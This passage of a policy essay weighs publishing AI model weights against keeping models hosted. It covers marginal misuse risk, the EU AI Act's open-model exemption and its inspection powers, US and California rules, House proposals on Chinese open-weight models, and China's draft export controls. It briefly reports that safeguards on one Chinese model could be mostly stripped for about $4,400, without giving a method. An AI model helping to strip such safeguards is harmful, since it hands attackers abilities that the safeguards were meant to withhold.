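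Releasing weights has less effect on some other problems. It doesn't reveal the training data, which researchers need to trace where a model's biases came from. It also does little about the small number of companies that supply AI chips. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open models usually don't see how people use their models, which makes the models harder to improve.

Many of these benefits don't require the strongest model. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Neither would lose anything if Anthropic withheld its best model's weights for another year. The delay would hurt researchers studying behaviour that only the strongest models show, businesses that need top performance on confidential data, and security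 teams without early access. Publishing the weights later would eventually serve most of them, and would add less risk by then.

### When withholding one more model changes the outcome

Withholding a model's weights protects people only if the weights would let attackers do something harmful that they can't already do, or can't do as cheaply, with another model. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, four weeks after Moonshot published a model that scored higher on Raschka's index. If that index were a good guide to misuse, keeping Ergo private would have achieved very little. Publishing the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index, would have helped attackers much more. But a model with a lower score on a general index can still be better at a particular dangerous task, so a developer needs to compare its model with the best downloadable one on each serious kind of misuse.

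The provider also has to keep the ability from spreading in other ways. If thieves can copy the weights, rivals can train their own models on the answers, or users can easily get past the safeguards, customers put up with the drawbacks of hosting while attackers still get much of what they want.

The delay before similar weights can be downloaded helps defenders only if they can use it to prepare. A browser maker can fix a flaw and update its users within weeks, but a health agency could not develop and stockpile a vaccine against an unfamiliar disease in three months. For the agency, a delay that short would mostly postpone the danger. That still has some value when the possible harm is very great, but defenders would need a delay of years to prepare.

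How much withholding helps also depends on what other developers release. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders a lead from April until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Since then, the restrictions have denied attackers only the things Mythos Preview does better than GLM-5.3.

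## How do governments treat hosted models and released weights?

A company that withholds its weights can't stop a rival from publishing similar ones, but a government can regulate both companies. Some rules apply to using a model, wherever it runs, and others to holding its weights or sending them abroad. As of December 2026, the European Union and the United States let developers publish the weights of even very capable models. China has proposed export controls that would restrict some transfers abroad.

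### Europe's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that selling access through an API and offering a download both count as doing this. Either way, the provider has to keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

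*Article 53* of the Act frees developers of open models from both kinds of documentation. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and publish its weights and a description of its architecture and use. The Commission adds that they must not charge for the model. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Many licences that people call open would not qualify. According to *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, a developer loses the exemption by allowing only research or non-commercial use, or by requiring an extra licence from companies with more than a certain number of users.

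The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a model with 70 billion weights would reach that limit after about 24 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the same rule its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

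The EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Article 55 also requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the machines it runs on. Recital 115 explains that this protection should cover accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing the weights. Neither text sets a standard as specific as RAND's security levels. Developers may still publish weights on purpose under these provisions, but they must then manage the risks without being able to monitor users or close their accounts.

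Business customers can adapt a model without taking on all these duties. A customer who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and then has to document only the changes. For the 70-billion-weight model above, the threshold is about 8 trillion more tokens of training. The customer with 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens has only 1 million. But a customer who picks an exempt open model has no right to the documentation that a hosted provider would owe it, and has to rely on what the developer published.

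### The Commission's right to look inside

The AI Act gives the Commission access to models that outside auditors have otherwise had to negotiate. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model when documents are not enough to check the provider's compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. When it requests access, the Commission must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

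*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the extent of this access. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may ask for access to everything the provider's own employees can reach. It can make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluators, which would help keep their test questions secret. If the Commission finds preliminary evidence of a violation and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

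Researchers can get access only if the Commission appoints them as independent experts, from its scientific panel or through an open call or tender. They have no right of access for their own projects. The Commission has to consider any contract an expert has had with a provider in the past 12 months. This protects independence, but it could make it harder to appoint the people with the most experience of frontier models, who often gained that experience by working under agreements with the companies. Experts also need their own security procedures.

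A researcher can study a published model without asking permission from the Commission or the developer. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a university experimenting with its own model doesn't have to meet these requirements.

### American policy on weights

The US government has considered controls on model weights several times but has kept no general ones. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported on whether to restrict open-weight models. It assessed their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with warning thresholds agreed in advance, and be ready to act if a model crossed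 one.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the most advanced closed weights, those of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for some firms from the United States and allied countries. Foreign customers could still have used hosted models, because this would not have involved exporting the weights. Published weights were exempt, so a developer who needed a licence to send weights to a foreign data centre could have published them without one.

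The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models but said that whether to release one was "fundamentally up to the developer".

In June 2026, the government ordered restrictions on access to two hosted models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could do so only because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers the company controlled.

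California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, including by their own staff. Developers choose the security measures, and they may still publish their weights because the requirement covers only unreleased ones. American customers may use both hosted models and models with published weights. Researchers may study any published model, but they need the company's permission to examine a hosted model's internals.

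### Chinese weights in American products

The most recent American proposals would promote open weights from American developers and discourage the use of Chinese ones. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, made them in a joint report published on 20 November 2026. The committees examined how American companies build Chinese open-weight models into their products, and whether those companies have a good American alternative (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

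Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises three companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer, because a company that has downloaded a model's weights needs no further dealings with its developer.

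In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American phone carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions.

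DoorDash's evidence suggests that the comparison is weak, because software is easier to replace than radios on thousands of towers. The company said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Finding the models may be harder than replacing them, since people can rename and adapt a downloaded model and pass it on inside another product. For example, the public learned which model Composer 2 was based on only after an independent developer identified it.

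The chairmen make 12 recommendations, including:

- an American open-weight initiative, for which The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story, reports that they want developers to have access to federal computers
- a standard for tracing where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product
- a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions of critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver for federal uses
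- systematic government testing of Chinese models

Even if Congress adopted all of these proposals, most private companies could keep using Chinese models. But a federal contractor would have to check what its software contains and might have to replace some of it.

The proposed ban addresses dependence and hidden behaviour better than it addresses misuse. The chairmen also worry about hacking, and cite breaches of several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They add that the safeguards on Z.ai's newest model could be mostly removed for an estimated $4,400. Federal purchasing rules don't bind criminals, so the ban would not stop them from using these models or removing their safeguards. An American open-weight model of similar ability would give companies a replacement, but also give attackers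 another model to download.

The White House was also considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to the same Reuters story, partly to avoid a restriction that could anger industry or Beijing. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill covered by MeriTalk, would bar federal agencies from using models from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party unless they get special approval.

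Purchasing rules can also affect open models from friendly countries. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to a draft federal purchasing clause because it might exclude open-source AI. The General Services Administration issued the clause around the start of October. Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* found that some of the earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

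### China's line between a service and a transfer

China's draft export controls distinguish most clearly between using a model and possessing it. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying models overseas if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

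Which rules apply could depend on where the server is. A Chinese company could let a customer in Germany use a restricted model on a server in Shanghai without an export licence. It would probably need a licence to put the same model on a server in Frankfurt, whether to give the customer faster answers or to keep the data in Europe.

China's export control catalogue prohibits the export of some technologies and restricts others, which companies can still export if they follow the procedure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that, under a proposed revision, the prohibited category would include core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Few of the general models that foreigners download are likely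 to fit that description. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), developers have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, both for releasing models openly and for licensing them overseas. This suggests that a first release counts as a transfer, and that the exemption for public technology mainly helps people who use or pass on weights that are already public.

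Foreign customers can keep using Chinese APIs and the weights they have downloaded, but they can't count on getting the next version. The House chairmen say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Researchers abroad can still study published models and papers, but a Chinese researcher would probably need a licence to share unpublished restricted technology with a foreign partner.

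### Which way the rules push developers

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation exemption | In force | Towards release, for models without systemic risk |
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | In force | Towards hosting, if the developer needs monitoring to control the risk |
| US AI Action Plan | Federal policy | Encourages release but leaves the choice to the company |
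| California's rule on securing weights | In force | Neither |
| House chairmen's plan for American open models | Proposed | Towards release |
| China's export controls | Draft, with registration for some transfers | Towards hosting from China, with an easier route for open releases |

These effects are probably small compared with the commercial ones. A developer that earns billions from API access won't release the weights of its best model just to avoid some documentation, and Moonshot had its own reasons to release Kimi.

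Some rules also depend on what other developers have released. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes commitments to protect weights from theft, but exempts models less capable than one anyone can download. The withdrawn American rule had a similar exception for closed weights. If regulators used Raschka's index to compare models, any private model that scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 would be exempt from the Code's security commitments.

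This follows the marginal-risk argument, but it also lets a developer in one country lower the security required in another by releasing a model, even if the second country's regulators would have preferred that the model not be released.
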